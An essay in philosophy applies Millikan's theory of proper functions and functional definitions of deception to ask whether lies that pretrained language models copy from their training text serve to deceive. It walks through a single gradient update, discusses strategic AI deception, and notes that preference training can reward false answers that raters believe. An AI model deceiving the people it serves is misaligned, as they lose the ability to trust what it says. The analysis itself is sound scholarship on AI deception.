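# Do Lies Copied by Pretrained Language Models Have a Deceptive Function?

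## What is a proper function, and what makes one direct or derived?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. The models behind today's chatbots acquire this ability in pretraining, the first stage of training, by learning to predict what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of existing writing. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Some of the writing used in pretraining is dishonest, such as scam emails, planted reviews and propaganda, and a base model learns to continue that as well.

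Suppose someone gives a base model the first half of a con man's letter, which says that a distant relative has died and left the reader some money. The model continues the letter, adding that the bank will release the money once the reader pays a fee of four hundred dollars. The relative and the bank don't exist, but a man who receives the letter believes it and pays. The con man wrote his half so that somebody would believe it, but it is much less clear that the model's half exists for that purpose, because the model learned to write such sentences by predicting text, and no victim's payment played any part in its training.

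To say whether the model intended to deceive, we would first have to settle whether a program of this kind has intentions at all. Some philosophers and biologists avoid this problem with a functional account, on which behaviour is deceptive when its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it. A harmless fly with wasp-like stripes deceives birds, for example, though it doesn't intend to. On this account, whether the letter is deceptive depends on its function, so we need to know what gives a thing a function.

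In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a thing's proper function, roughly, as an effect it is there to bring about because of its history, whether or not it ever does. She wanted one definition to cover body organs, tools, animal signals and sentences, which makes it a natural one to apply to language models. She explains in *Biofunctions* (2002) that she took "proper" in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own". The word implies no approval, so a thumbscrew has a proper function, and a lie may have one too.

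### Function as a matter of history

A badly made can opener may never open a can, but opening cans is still its function, which is why people call it a broken can opener. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) rests much of its case on similar examples, such as a diseased heart that cannot pump and a mating display that attracts no mate. These examples are hard to explain if a thing's function is whatever it can currently do.

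The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that the function of a part is what it presently contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Clouds, in this sense, have the function of making rain within the water cycle. Millikan does not object to this as an account of how systems work. But as Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) point out in *Millikan and Her Critics*, a function in Cummins's sense is always something the part actually succeeds in doing, so a part cannot fail to perform its function. For example, a cloud that passes without raining is not defective.

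Resemblance to things that do have a function is no better a guide. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar, and a glacier may by chance scratch the shape of the word "green" into a rock. Millikan denies that the driftwood is an oar or that the scratches are a word. The same holds for the model's half of the letter: that it reads just like a con man's work does not yet show that it has a con man's purpose. (It is not like the driftwood in every respect, of course. The likeness to con men's letters is no accident, since the model learned from such letters.)

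In her most notorious example, scattered molecules moving at random suddenly come together into an exact double of you. The double has something in its chest that pumps blood, and it scratches where it itches. On Millikan's definition, the thing in its chest does not have the function of pumping blood, and the scratching has no function either. Neither was copied from earlier hearts or earlier scratchings, and nothing that had a function produced them. No norms apply to the double, so no part of it can be defective.

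Many philosophers think this refutes the theory, because if your heart is for pumping blood, then so is its perfect duplicate. Millikan answers that her definition of "function" is theoretical, like a chemist's definition of water as H2O, and is not an analysis of what people have in mind when they use the word. People can be wrong about which cases fit a theoretical definition, just as competent speakers have mistaken fool's gold for gold. She gives the same answer to the objection that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection. She adds that in the actual world nothing as well organised as a living body arises without the right history. Present abilities are therefore a reliable sign of function, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but they are not what function consists in.

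The reply is fair, but someone who insists that the double's heart is for pumping can say that he is interested in a different notion of function. The remark about dependable signs is harder to apply to the letter. When Millikan made it in 1989, anything that wrote a plausible begging letter was a person with a reason to write it. A program that learned to write by prediction might produce the sign without what it normally indicates, so one has to look at the history itself.

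### Direct functions: copies

Millikan's short definition of 1989 has two parts. She calls it very rough, and says that it is necessary, and close to sufficient, for an item to have a proper function F that it meet one of these conditions:

1. The item is a reproduction of earlier items which, partly because of the properties it copies from them, actually did F, and the item exists because they did it.
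2. The item is the product of some earlier device which had F as a proper function in its circumstances, and which normally brings F about by producing an item of this sort.

Items that meet the condition on copies have direct proper functions, and items that meet the condition on products have derived ones. The definition is recursive because the condition on products refers to the proper functions of the producer, which may themselves be derived. The chain has to end in something that has its function through copying. For example, a wooden spoon has a function because a carver made it for stirring, and the carver's purpose has a function because human minds form purposes using capacities that natural selection has preserved.

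*Meaning naturalised* (2019), a lecture handout on Millikan's 1984 book, divides reproduction into three parts. The copy and the original share properties. A law explains why they share them, so the likeness is not chance. Finally, the copy depends causally on the original. One test is whether the copy would have differed had the original differed, as a photocopy would. Two cars off the same assembly line are not copies of each other, since a dent in the first would not have appeared in the second, but both are copies of the prototype. Copying can also be indirect. Parents pass on genes, and a child's heart grows from them rather than being copied directly from a parent's heart. A series of items, each reproduced from earlier ones, forms a lineage.

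Millikan requires a contrast with competitors as well as a lineage, because each stage of a cycle helps to bring about its own return and yet need not have a function. Some items must have had the trait and others lacked it, the trait must have caused the effect, and the items with the trait must have left more copies because of that effect. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, the trait was "selected for" the effect and did not merely happen to survive. The first item of its kind, such as a new mutation, therefore has no direct function yet, however useful it turns out to be.

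Words, as well as genes, can have direct functions. Speakers keep saying "hello" because hearers keep responding to it in a certain way, and that keeps the word in the language. Millikan's *The Language–Thought Partnership* treats the survival of words and grammatical forms as a process much like natural selection. An effect can be a function without being common. Eyes may blink more often at things that would never have hit them than at things that would, but blinking still has the function of protecting the eye, because it has done so often enough to be worth keeping. Similarly, a child who teases for sweets can keep teasing despite many refusals.

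Most things with a direct function have several, one leading to the next. A heart contracts, moving blood that brings oxygen to the organs so they can do their own work. Millikan thinks there is no such thing as *the* function of a biological device.

### Derived functions: products

The condition on copies appears to rule out functions for anything new. A sentence nobody has uttered before, or a new kind of tool, has no earlier examples whose success could explain it. Millikan addresses this difficulty with the example of an adding machine. It returns 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on another, but in one sense it does the same thing both times, which is to produce the sum of the numbers entered. Its function is relational, meaning that it is supposed to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something already given. She recommends describing functions in the most general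 terms that still explain how the thing works. In Sober's example, a population of fruit flies develops thicker skins over many generations of heat stress. Thick skins would keep out cold just as well, by the same principle, so their function is insulation, not protection from heat in particular. An adding machine that looked up each sum in a huge stored table would be an exception, because no general principle would explain why it got every sum right.

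The standard biological example is the chameleon. A mechanism in its skin rearranges pigment, and the relational function of that mechanism is to give the animal the colour of whatever it is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a brown branch, the mechanism has the adapted function of turning the skin brown. An adapted function is the relational function applied to a particular case. Being brown has no function in general, since on a green leaf it would be a failure.

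Now consider the particular pattern on the skin. It may be one that no chameleon has ever displayed before, as Ryder and colleagues remark, and so nothing could have selected it. It nevertheless has the function of concealing the animal from predators, and it takes that function from the mechanism that made it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, draws from Millikan's book an exact statement of when this happens. An item has an effect F2 as a derived function when:

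1. its producer has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
2. the producer achieves F2 by first achieving F1;
3. the producer made the item in a way that approximates to the way in which it has historically achieved F1.

For the chameleon, F1 is matching the background and F2 is concealment. The pigment mechanism has both functions, it conceals the animal by first matching the background, and it made this pattern in more or less the usual way. The pattern therefore has concealment as a derived function. (Roloff adds the caution that real chameleons may change colour partly in order to signal to one another. The example only illustrates the definitions.)

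A producer must achieve F2 by way of F1, which limits the functions its product can acquire. Waterfowl feathers keep the birds warm and also trap air that keeps them afloat, but neither benefit comes about through the other. Likewise, blood carries both oxygen and hormones. Roloff adopts Millikan's restriction that a product acquires only those functions of its producer that come later in the same chain, after the making of the product.

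A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of the dance corresponds by a fixed rule to the direction of the nectar. The mechanism that produces dances has the functions of producing a dance that fits the location, thereby sending other bees there, and thereby bringing in nectar. If the nectar lies to the south-east, the dance has the derived functions of sending bees south-east and of bringing in nectar. Only the first is adapted to this occasion, since every dance has the second. If something disrupts the dance so that it points north, it still has the function of bringing in nectar, but it sends the other bees the wrong way.

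According to Millikan, this dance has a direct function besides its derived one, even if no bee has ever danced precisely this dance before. All dances of the species cause other bees to fly in a direction that bears a given relation to the dance, and under that general description this dance does have ancestors. Sentences can have two functions in much the same way, one from the language and one from the speaker, and the two can conflict.

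According to Roloff, Justin Garson, who defends a rival theory, finds this account inelegant because Millikan first denies direct functions to anything that isn't a copy, then introduces derived functions to give such things a lesser kind of function. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing new. Some mechanisms, such as the chameleon's pigment mechanism, plainly have relational functions, and talk of adapted and derived functions only redescribes these with the particular circumstances filled in. That seems right, but as Roloff also notes, if a producer has no function, its products have no derived function either. Anyone who wants to credit a new thing with a derived function must therefore find a producer that already has the function in question.

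Learned states can also have derived functions. A young sea otter learns from its mother what to eat. Millikan describes the learning mechanism as having a relational function, roughly to make the pup disposed to eat whatever its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the state that forms in the pup has the derived function of getting it to collect and eat sea urchins, even if natural selection never favoured urchins in particular. Another pup, whose mother eats abalones, may end up with a state whose function concerns abalones.

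Roloff's third condition uses the word "approximates", which is deliberately loose. For Millikan, a mechanism that forms beliefs has the function of forming true ones. If only beliefs formed in exactly the historically successful way had functions, every belief would be true, and a malformed product could never count as a failure. But the degree of approximation remains, in her word, "undefined". This makes some cases hard to settle. Normally a rewarding experience releases dopamine in the brain, which strengthens the connections behind whatever behaviour led to the reward. Some drugs release dopamine directly, without a rewarding outcome, and strengthen the habit of taking the drug. Garson and David Papineau deny that the habit's function of seeking the drug derives from the normal learning system. Roloff replies that the strengthening works as it always has and only the source of the dopamine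 is unusual, so the resulting connections still have derived functions. With no measure of closeness to the historical pattern, it is hard to say who is right, and the same difficulty will arise for any producer that does something close to, but not exactly, what it was selected for.

### Two stages of training

Under these definitions, there are two ways the model's half of the letter could have the function of misleading its reader. It could be a copy in a lineage of texts that people kept copying because earlier ones fooled their readers. Or it could be the product of something whose own functions include misleading people, whether that is the model, the company that trained it or the person who typed the opening. Either way, the answer depends on how the model came to write as it does.

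In pretraining, engineers first break a vast body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. To write, the finished model picks a next token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Most chatbots then go through reward training, in which the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In preference training, the scores reflect which answers people liked better, often as predicted by a second model. In other kinds of reinforcement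 learning, the score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. It is disputable whether either stage amounts to selection in Millikan's sense, but nobody reacts to what the model writes during pretraining, whereas a person in preference training who believes a false answer and rates it highly for that reason makes the model more likely to write answers of that kind.

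## What functions does a human lie have?

Whether a model's falsehoods could inherit a deceptive function from the lies in its training text depends partly on which functions those lies had. A lie usually has at least two functions, and they conflict.

### Misleading as a function

Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give a predator alarm call when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and lets the caller get at the food. A capuchin may also give the call because it mistakes something harmless for a predator. Both calls mislead the group, but only the first looks like deception. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, think that a definition of deception must distinguish it from such errors to be useful. They also think that a good definition should, other things being equal, include the cases that scientists and ordinary speakers call deception, in animals or in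 people.

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This easily separates deception from error, because honest mistakes are unintentional. The definition works less well for animals. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the *Photinus* males they attract. Almost everyone would call this deception, even though hardly anyone would say that fireflies have intentions about what other fireflies believe.

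Biologists therefore usually replace the intention with costs and benefits. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives the idea a precise form, in which the amount of information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q is

I(m, q) = log₂( P(q | m) / P(q) )

Here P(q) is the probability of the state before the signal, and P(q | m) is its probability given the signal. If a flash raises the probability that a *Photinus* female is waiting in the grass from a quarter to a half, it carries one bit of information about that state. If the firefly is really a *Photuris*, the flash carries misinformation, because it has raised the probability of something untrue. On this view, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and if, in general, senders gain and receivers lose by signals of that type. The misleading signal keeps occurring because senders regularly gain from it, not by accident.

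Artiga and Paternotte reject the requirement that the deceiver gain or the victim lose, mainly because of human lies. They cite the economists Uri Gneezy and Sanjiv Erat, who sort lies by whether the liar and the target each gain or lose. All four combinations occur. For example, some people in Erat and Gneezy's study told a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot, and a person who spreads a vicious rumour may harm his own reputation along with his victim's. All of these are lies, so gain and loss can't be part of what makes something deceptive.

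The argument is weaker for animals. Artiga and Paternotte found no real case of an animal that deceives at its own expense, and had to invent examples. In one, monkeys warn their relatives of a new predator by using the call for a different one, which exposes the caller but still gets the others to move. But the human cases are enough if the definition is meant to cover people too. Artiga and Paternotte accept that deceivers usually gain, since traits usually spread by benefiting their bearers, and that the deceived usually lose, since false beliefs tend to lead to bad choices.

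Their own definition has two conditions. Something is deceptive if:

1. it has the function of causing misinformation in someone, or of keeping someone from acquiring a particular piece of information; and
2. it actually does so.

"Function" has a historical sense here, much as it does for Millikan. Capuchin alarm calls exist because they have often enough warned of a predator, so a mistaken call misleads the group without having the function of misleading it. The false mating signal of a *Photuris* female exists because such signals fooled males. The definition also covers cases without a signal. Some passion flowers, for instance, have structures that look like butterfly eggs, which deter butterflies whose larvae would eat the plant.

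A human lie usually gets its function from an intention. When Bill Clinton told the public that he had not had sexual relations with "that woman", his words had the function of producing a false belief because he intended them to. The second condition, that someone actually comes to hold the false belief, is needed because "deceive", like "convince", implies success. A lie that nobody believes still has a deceptive function, even though it deceives nobody. Whether a language model's falsehoods have a deceptive function is therefore a question about the first condition only.

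Artiga and Paternotte argue that a trait need not be universal or permanent to have a function. They are answering the objection that deception never lasts long enough to acquire one, because victims keep getting better at detecting tricks and deceivers keep changing them. Only some male scorpion flies imitate females to collect the insects that other males bring as courtship gifts, but the behaviour is plainly an adaptation. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Artiga and Paternotte hold that a fairly recent history of selection is enough to give a trait a function. This matters for written deception too, because swindlers have to change their wording as readers come to recognise it.

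### Must the deceiver intend it?

Many philosophers would still keep the intention requirement for people. If someone accuses me of deceiving him and I show that I never meant to mislead him, I seem to have answered the accusation, even if I owe him an apology for carelessness.

The hard cases for this view are those in which nobody intends to mislead people, yet it is no accident that they are misled. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils, because large pupils were fashionable. One explanation of the fashion is that pupils widen when a person looks at someone who arouses them, so the drops gave admirers a false impression of interest. If that is right, the practice lasted because it misled people, though the women did not know this and only wanted to look beautiful. On the functional account, they were deceiving their admirers. A defender of the traditional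 definition can answer that they misled their admirers without deceiving them, and the disagreement is then largely about the word "deceive". The choice of definition matters little for ordinary lies, because a liar intends to mislead and the lie gets its function from that intention, but it matters a great deal for a text that nobody wrote with any such intention.

Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, tries to keep something like the intention requirement without assuming that AI systems have minds. He defines simpler versions of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires. A system g-believes P and g-desires Q if it has two internal states that together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about Q if P is true. The two states must also combine flexibly, so that a change in either can change the behaviour.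 A thermostat only just qualifies, with one state for the measured temperature and another for the target, while a table does not qualify because it has no range of behaviour.

In Thormann's terms, a system strategically deceives you if its behaviour gives you a false g-belief (or keeps you from a true one), it g-believes the opposite, and it behaves this way because it g-desires that you have the false g-belief and g-believes that this behaviour will produce it. A thermostat can't do this because it has no states that track anyone's beliefs. An opossum that plays dead whenever it is frightened doesn't do it either, because it responds the same way every time.

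Thormann supports his definition partly with a case of error. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. John makes fun of her for this, she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday. His false belief serves her goal of stopping the mockery, so a definition based only on behaviour and goals would count Mary as a deceiver. This is a good objection to purely behavioural definitions, but not to the functional account. Mary told John the date to inform him, so her statement did not have the function of misleading him.

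Like Artiga and Paternotte, Thormann understands functions historically, but they disagree about what has the function. For Artiga and Paternotte it is the misleading thing itself, such as a call, a flash or a sentence, while for Thormann it is the internal states that guide the behaviour. Thormann concedes that his definition is not adequate for beings with real beliefs and intentions, so it does not compete with accounts of human lies. He offers it as an account of flexible deception, which is adjusted to a particular victim and which he considers more dangerous than a fixed trick. A text could therefore have the function of misleading people even if its producer could not deceive strategically.

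### Two functions in one sentence

Most lies are ordinary statements in the indicative mood, the sentence form we use for stating facts. This form has its own function, whatever a particular speaker wants. Millikan explains in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* how the form acquires this function. Children copy the form from adults. Speakers keep using it because hearers often believe what they say, and hearers keep believing because what they hear is often true and therefore useful to them. Nobody has to follow a rule deliberately, and we learn to believe what people tell us in much the way we learn how close to stand to them in conversation.

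Millikan calls the direct function of a language form its stabilizing function. An imperative's stabilizing function is to get the hearer to do something, a question's is to get a true answer, and an indicative's is to produce a true belief.

A particular utterance also has a derived function, which comes from the speaker's purpose. That purpose can include steps the speaker has never thought about. In Millikan's example, a small child says "More juice!" One function of her words may be to make her mother believe that she wants juice, even if the child has no concept of belief. In ordinary sincere speech, the derived function is the same as the function of the sentence form, as when I tell you that the shop is open because I want you to know it.

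The function that words have from their history can also differ from the function they get from the speaker's purpose. Suppose that someone has fixed a booby trap over a door and says to you, "Open the door," wanting only that you set off the trap. Millikan says that her words have two opposing proper functions. The words and the imperative mood have the function of getting you to open the door, because such sentences have a long history of getting people to do things. The utterance also has the function of getting you to spring the trap, because that was her purpose in making it. The two functions can also differ when someone is joking, is acting in a sketch, or has misunderstood the words.

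The speaker's function in this case is not what Millikan calls cooperative. A function is cooperative if the speaker normally fulfils it through a response whose own function is to complete what the speaker began. Giving instructions and obeying them fit together in this way, but the victim's habit of obeying instructions does not exist to set off traps. Millikan sorts requests, statements and the like by their cooperative functions, so the trap-setter has still asked the victim to open the door, and a liar has still told the listener something.

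Millikan describes the function of indicative sentences in one place as producing belief and in another as producing *true* belief. A successful lie would fulfil the first function. But hearers would stop believing indicative sentences if they were never true, so the truth of the beliefs is part of what keeps the form in use. The liar's purpose and the sentence's function therefore both require the hearer to believe what the sentence says, but the function requires that belief to be true, while the liar wants it to be false. Suppose I tell you that the shop is open, thinking that it is closed, and the owner has in fact just opened it. The sentence has fulfilled its function, but I have failed to deceive you about the shop.

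Lies do not show that the indicative has acquired a second stabilizing function of misleading people, because they depend on the habit of belief that true statements maintain. A lie's deceptive function therefore has to come from something other than its grammar, such as the liar's purpose.

Gloria Origgi and Dan Sperber accept Millikan's general theory of functions but reject her view of language. The main example in their paper, *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*, is a woman who puts cheesecake in front of a guest and says "Eat!" She is giving permission if he is shy, encouraging him if he has little appetite, and giving an order in other circumstances. Origgi and Sperber argue that the same form can lead to so many different beliefs and actions that none of these can be the response that keeps it in use. Hearers do reliably decode the words and use them as evidence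 of what the speaker means. On this view, the direct function of a linguistic device is to provide that evidence, and whether to believe or obey the speaker is a separate matter. People who believed whatever they understood would be like people under hypnosis, and any liar could exploit them.

If this is right, a liar's sentence fully performs its function as soon as the hearer understands it, and the conflict that Millikan describes largely disappears. Millikan could answer that a function need not be performed reliably, as the example of blinking shows. But this doesn't answer the objection about the variety of responses, which is harder to meet for "Eat!" than for a plain statement of fact. This dispute is about the function of the sentence form, though. On either view, the utterance can also have the function of producing a false belief, because the liar made it for that purpose.

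### Three lies

Lies get their deceptive function from different sources, and some sentences that state a lie have no deceptive function. Three examples illustrate these differences.

On Wednesday Anna writes to her manager, "I sent you the report on Monday." She hasn't finished the report, and she hopes the manager will blame the mail system and give her another day. The sentence's stabilizing function is to give the manager a true belief about whether she sent it on Monday. The email's derived function is to give him a false one and so protect Anna from blame.

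The words and grammar of Anna's lie are old, but she made up the claim for this occasion rather than copying it from an earlier lie, so no past success of the same lie explains why she told it. Artiga and Paternotte report that the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, following Millikan, concluded that a single intention of this kind cannot confer a function, because functions require copying. They respond by adopting a looser notion of function, but Millikan's theory already allows for the case. In her theory a product can take its function from its producer, and she says explicitly that human acts have whatever functions their performers intended. The email's deceptive function still depends entirely on Anna. If she had unknowingly sent the wrong file on Monday and written the same sentence in good faith, it would be false but would not have the function of misleading anyone.

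Con men copy scam letters from one another. Suppose that many versions of the letter about the dead relative are in circulation, and that con men reuse only the versions that bring in money. Eventually, a certain wording survives ("the bank will release the funds on receipt of a small fee") because readers believed it and paid. Each sentence in the letter has its ordinary stabilizing function, and each copy has a derived function that comes from its sender's purpose. But the wording also has a direct function, to mislead readers and so bring in money.

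This last function does not depend on the sender's intentions. Suppose the gang hires a clerk to copy out the letters, and he believes the story about the inheritance. He intends to give the readers good news, so on the traditional definition he deceives nobody. On the functional account the letters are still deceptive, because the function of their wording is to mislead.

The letter has the function of misleading people only if con men kept reusing its wording at least partly because it fooled readers. A few readers may see through the letter and send money anyway, out of pity for someone reduced to writing it. If con men kept reusing the wording only because of such payments, it would have the function of bringing in money but not of misleading people. The fact that the letter is false and brings in money therefore does not establish that it does so by fooling its readers.

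In a novel, a character called Hale tells a police inspector, "I was at home all evening." Two chapters earlier, the reader watched him climb over the victim's garden wall. In the story, Hale says he was at home in order to mislead the inspector. But Hale doesn't exist, and neither does his intention, so it cannot give a real sentence a function. The novelist wrote the sentence so that readers would recognise Hale as a liar. That is its derived function, and it requires readers not to believe what Hale says.

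The function of the indicative form is less clear. By analogy with Millikan's sketch actor, it may keep its stabilizing function of producing true belief, which then conflicts with the novelist's purpose. But Millikan also suggests that sarcasm is a separate convention that overrides the normal function of the words, and storytelling may work the same way. On either account, no part of the sentence has the function of giving the reader a false belief about where anyone was that evening. Some detective stories are meant to mislead the reader, but this one isn't. If a real suspect wrote the same sentence to a real inspector to hide what he had done, it would have the deceptive function that Hale's sentence has only in the story.

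## What does next-token prediction select for?

Anna's email has a deceptive function because she wanted to fool her manager, and the wording of the scam letter has one because earlier versions fooled their readers. The functions of whatever pretraining builds into a model likewise depend on which of its effects explain why it is there. We can see much of the answer in a single training step.

### One update

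Suppose a company includes Anna's correspondence in its pretraining text. To keep the numbers small, suppose her manager instead asked when she had sent the report, and she replied with one word, "Monday," although she had never sent it.

The training program gives the model the text up to her reply. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, but suppose this one has only three, and the model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.2, "Tuesday" 0.5 and "never" 0.3.

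The program then looks up the token that actually comes next and calculates the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln P(actual next token) = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61

If the model had been certain of "Monday", the loss would have been zero. It grows as the probability of the actual token shrinks.

Next, the program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each score went up. For the token that came next, the gradient is its probability minus 1, and for every other token it is its probability.

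| Token | Probability before | Gradient on its score | Probability after one large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.46 |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.31 |
| never | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.23 |

A negative gradient means that a higher score would lower the loss, so the program moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. Subtracting the full gradient from each score gives the last column, and the loss falls to about 0.78. In practice the program can't set the scores directly, so it adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. It calculates how each parameter affected the scores, then shifts all the parameters very slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, usually for many passages of text at once.

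The true answer was "never", and the update made it less probable because Anna lied. If she had sent the report on Monday, the text and the update would have been the same. Williams (2025) makes the general point in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that pretraining is not sensitive to whether a likely continuation is false, so it does not select against falsehood as such.

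The gradients stay at −0.8, +0.5 and +0.3 whether the manager believed Anna, doubted her or never opened the message, too. If the text includes his reply, the model is also trained to predict those tokens, and the losses on them can change how it processes Anna's message. But the manager was reacting to Anna, not to anything the model wrote.

No one reacts to the model's own guess either. The model favoured "Tuesday", but no manager got a message containing "Tuesday", and the program moves on to the next token of the existing text. Engineers may print samples to check how training is going, but the update doesn't use them.

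Williams describes the program as adjusting the model when its best guess was wrong. That is a simplification, because the program also adjusts a model that guessed correctly but was less than certain. Suppose that in ten conversations just like this one, people answer "Monday" six times, "Tuesday" three times and "never" once. The average gradient on each score is then the model's probability minus the share of people who gave that answer, which makes −0.4 for "Monday" and +0.2 for each of the others. It reaches zero only when the model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies with which people write things. (Those frequencies may themselves depend on which lies have worked, but that is a fact about the people who wrote the text.)

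### What training keeps

Williams takes his account of success from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the disposition that produced it. A frog has the habit of snapping at small dark things that fly past because such things have usually been flies, which feed frogs. A frog that catches a speck of dirt has therefore failed, even though it did what frogs do. According to Shea, both natural selection and learning from feedback can set such a standard, and Williams treats pretraining as learning from feedback.

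Pretraining strengthens a disposition to give probable continuations. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. People go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A pretrained model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" now gives a false answer, but it succeeds by the standard used in pretraining. In Anna's case, "Monday" also succeeds by this standard because it is what she wrote.

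This is the function of the whole model, and its parts may have functions of their own, just as a heart valve does something different from the heart. A system trained only to predict tokens may contain more than statistics about tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. The formal description of training in *Taming AI Bots* (2023) is therefore not enough to support its conclusion that a pretrained model contains no meaning.

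*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or describing the board. The model learned to predict legal moves. They then trained a second program to read the position from the model's internal activity, and it misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they edited that activity to match a different position, the model's predictions changed accordingly. So the model was tracking the board, presumably because this helped it predict the next move.

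A model might track deceit for the same reason. Suppose that earlier in the text, Anna tells a friend that she hasn't started the report and is going to bluff. A model that used only the facts about the report would favour "never". A model with a component that detects when a writer is hiding something would favour "Monday", and would predict this text and many others better. Gradient descent would therefore tend to strengthen that component. Williams describes a close parallel, in which a model starts from the true capital of a country and then shifts its answer away from the truth because the text appears to come from someone who is bad at geography.

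Training kept this component because it registers that Anna is hiding something, which raises the probability the model assigns to what she actually wrote and so lowers the loss. The manager's false belief plays no part in this explanation. The component detects deceit as a smoke alarm detects smoke, which does not give it the function of producing deceit.

Whether a given model has such a component is an empirical question that fluent imitation of liars does not settle. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) discusses models that learned to predict routes through a street network. Their next-step predictions were almost perfect, but they often failed to encode the overall layout of the streets, and small disturbances led them to produce impossible routes. A model could likewise continue scam letters very well by using stock phrases,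 without representing that anyone is lying. According to *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), researchers still do not fully understand why prediction produces such widely useful internal states.

Williams suggests finding out what a component is for by altering it and measuring whether the model gets worse at the task it was trained on. He criticises an experiment by Chen and colleagues for not doing this. They found patterns in two pretrained models that seemed to encode latitude and longitude, and when they pushed a city's pattern away from its true position, the models got much worse at naming the country. But they scored the answers against the real map, whereas Williams thinks the right measure for a pretrained model is the probability it assigns to the text. For the component that registers deceit, the test would be whether weakening it raises the loss on text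 by liars, since pretraining never measured how many people the model's sentences fool.

### Modelling deceit well enough

Someone might reply that modelling deceit well enough amounts to having the function of deceiving. A model may need only a few stock excuses to predict a clumsy liar, but to predict a skilled con man it may have to work out what he would, such as what the reader already believes, what would make the reader suspicious and which wording will deceive the reader. *What do LLMs model?* (2025) distinguishes models that merely capture a body of text from those that possess or model the capacities that produced it. According to this reply, a model that predicts con men well enough would possess the capacities they use to deceive.

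This is partly right. A component, like a heart, can have a chain of functions, each serving the next. If training kept a component because it finds the wording most likely to fool a particular reader, and this helped predict what con men write, then finding such wording is one of its functions. But actually fooling the reader could not help during pretraining. Similarly, a fraud investigator may know exactly what a swindler will write next, and could perhaps make a good living as a swindler herself, but it doesn't follow that her skill is for swindling.

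The two functions also favour different words when the con man makes a mistake. Suppose he calls the dead relative Peter in the first paragraph and Paul in the second, and his readers notice. Something whose function was to fool readers should favour "Peter" in the second paragraph, but the pretraining update raises the probability of "Paul" because that is the next token in the text. If careless con men often make such slips, the best predictor will make them about as often. When a good liar fools everybody, the update makes his words more probable, but again only because he wrote them.

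Goldstein and Levinstein argue more generally that prediction can give a model functions beyond predicting the next token, because representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook, so training would select for the ability to track the relevant features of the world. This is a good reason to believe that a model could have the function of tracking deceit, but not that it has the function of deceiving, because predicting existing text only requires tracking the lies in it.

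*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) reports a bolder suggestion by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. They propose that a model may infer what counts as doing an activity correctly if its training text contains enough examples. For instance, GPT-4 can play tic-tac-toe without instructions. A scam succeeds if the victim pays, and a model could learn this from police reports and victims' complaints. But a model can learn this standard without being trained to meet it. Pretraining on a thousand games of tic-tac-toe moves the model towards predicting the losing player's moves as well as the winner's, and pretraining on scam letters likewise moves it towards predicting the ones nobody answered.

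Thormann's definition of strategic deception gives the same result for pretraining. It requires an internal state whose function is to guide behaviour towards giving somebody a false belief. A model that predicts Anna's words may well have a state corresponding to her wish that the manager should think the report is lost in the mail, but pretraining strengthened that state because it helped to predict her words. On Cummins's account, the state still contributes to a capacity to mislead people once someone uses the model with real readers, but this doesn't make misleading people its proper function.

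### Words and the world

A component that tracks deceit tracks something about people, but some philosophers doubt that pretraining could give a model any function concerned with the world outside text. Grindrod reports that Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that the prediction task is "intralinguistic", meaning that it concerns only how probable words are given other words. Butlin therefore doubted that the output of language models could be meaningful, though Grindrod notes that he has since modified his position.

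Grindrod accepts the point about pretraining, although he thinks that a model's words can get their meaning from the language they belong to. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on enough text in this language would probably learn to predict it well, and could write new passages in the same style. So a model can predict text well without having functions that concern the world. The conclusion is even clearer for deceit, because nobody can lie in a language without meanings, yet the training procedure would be exactly the same.

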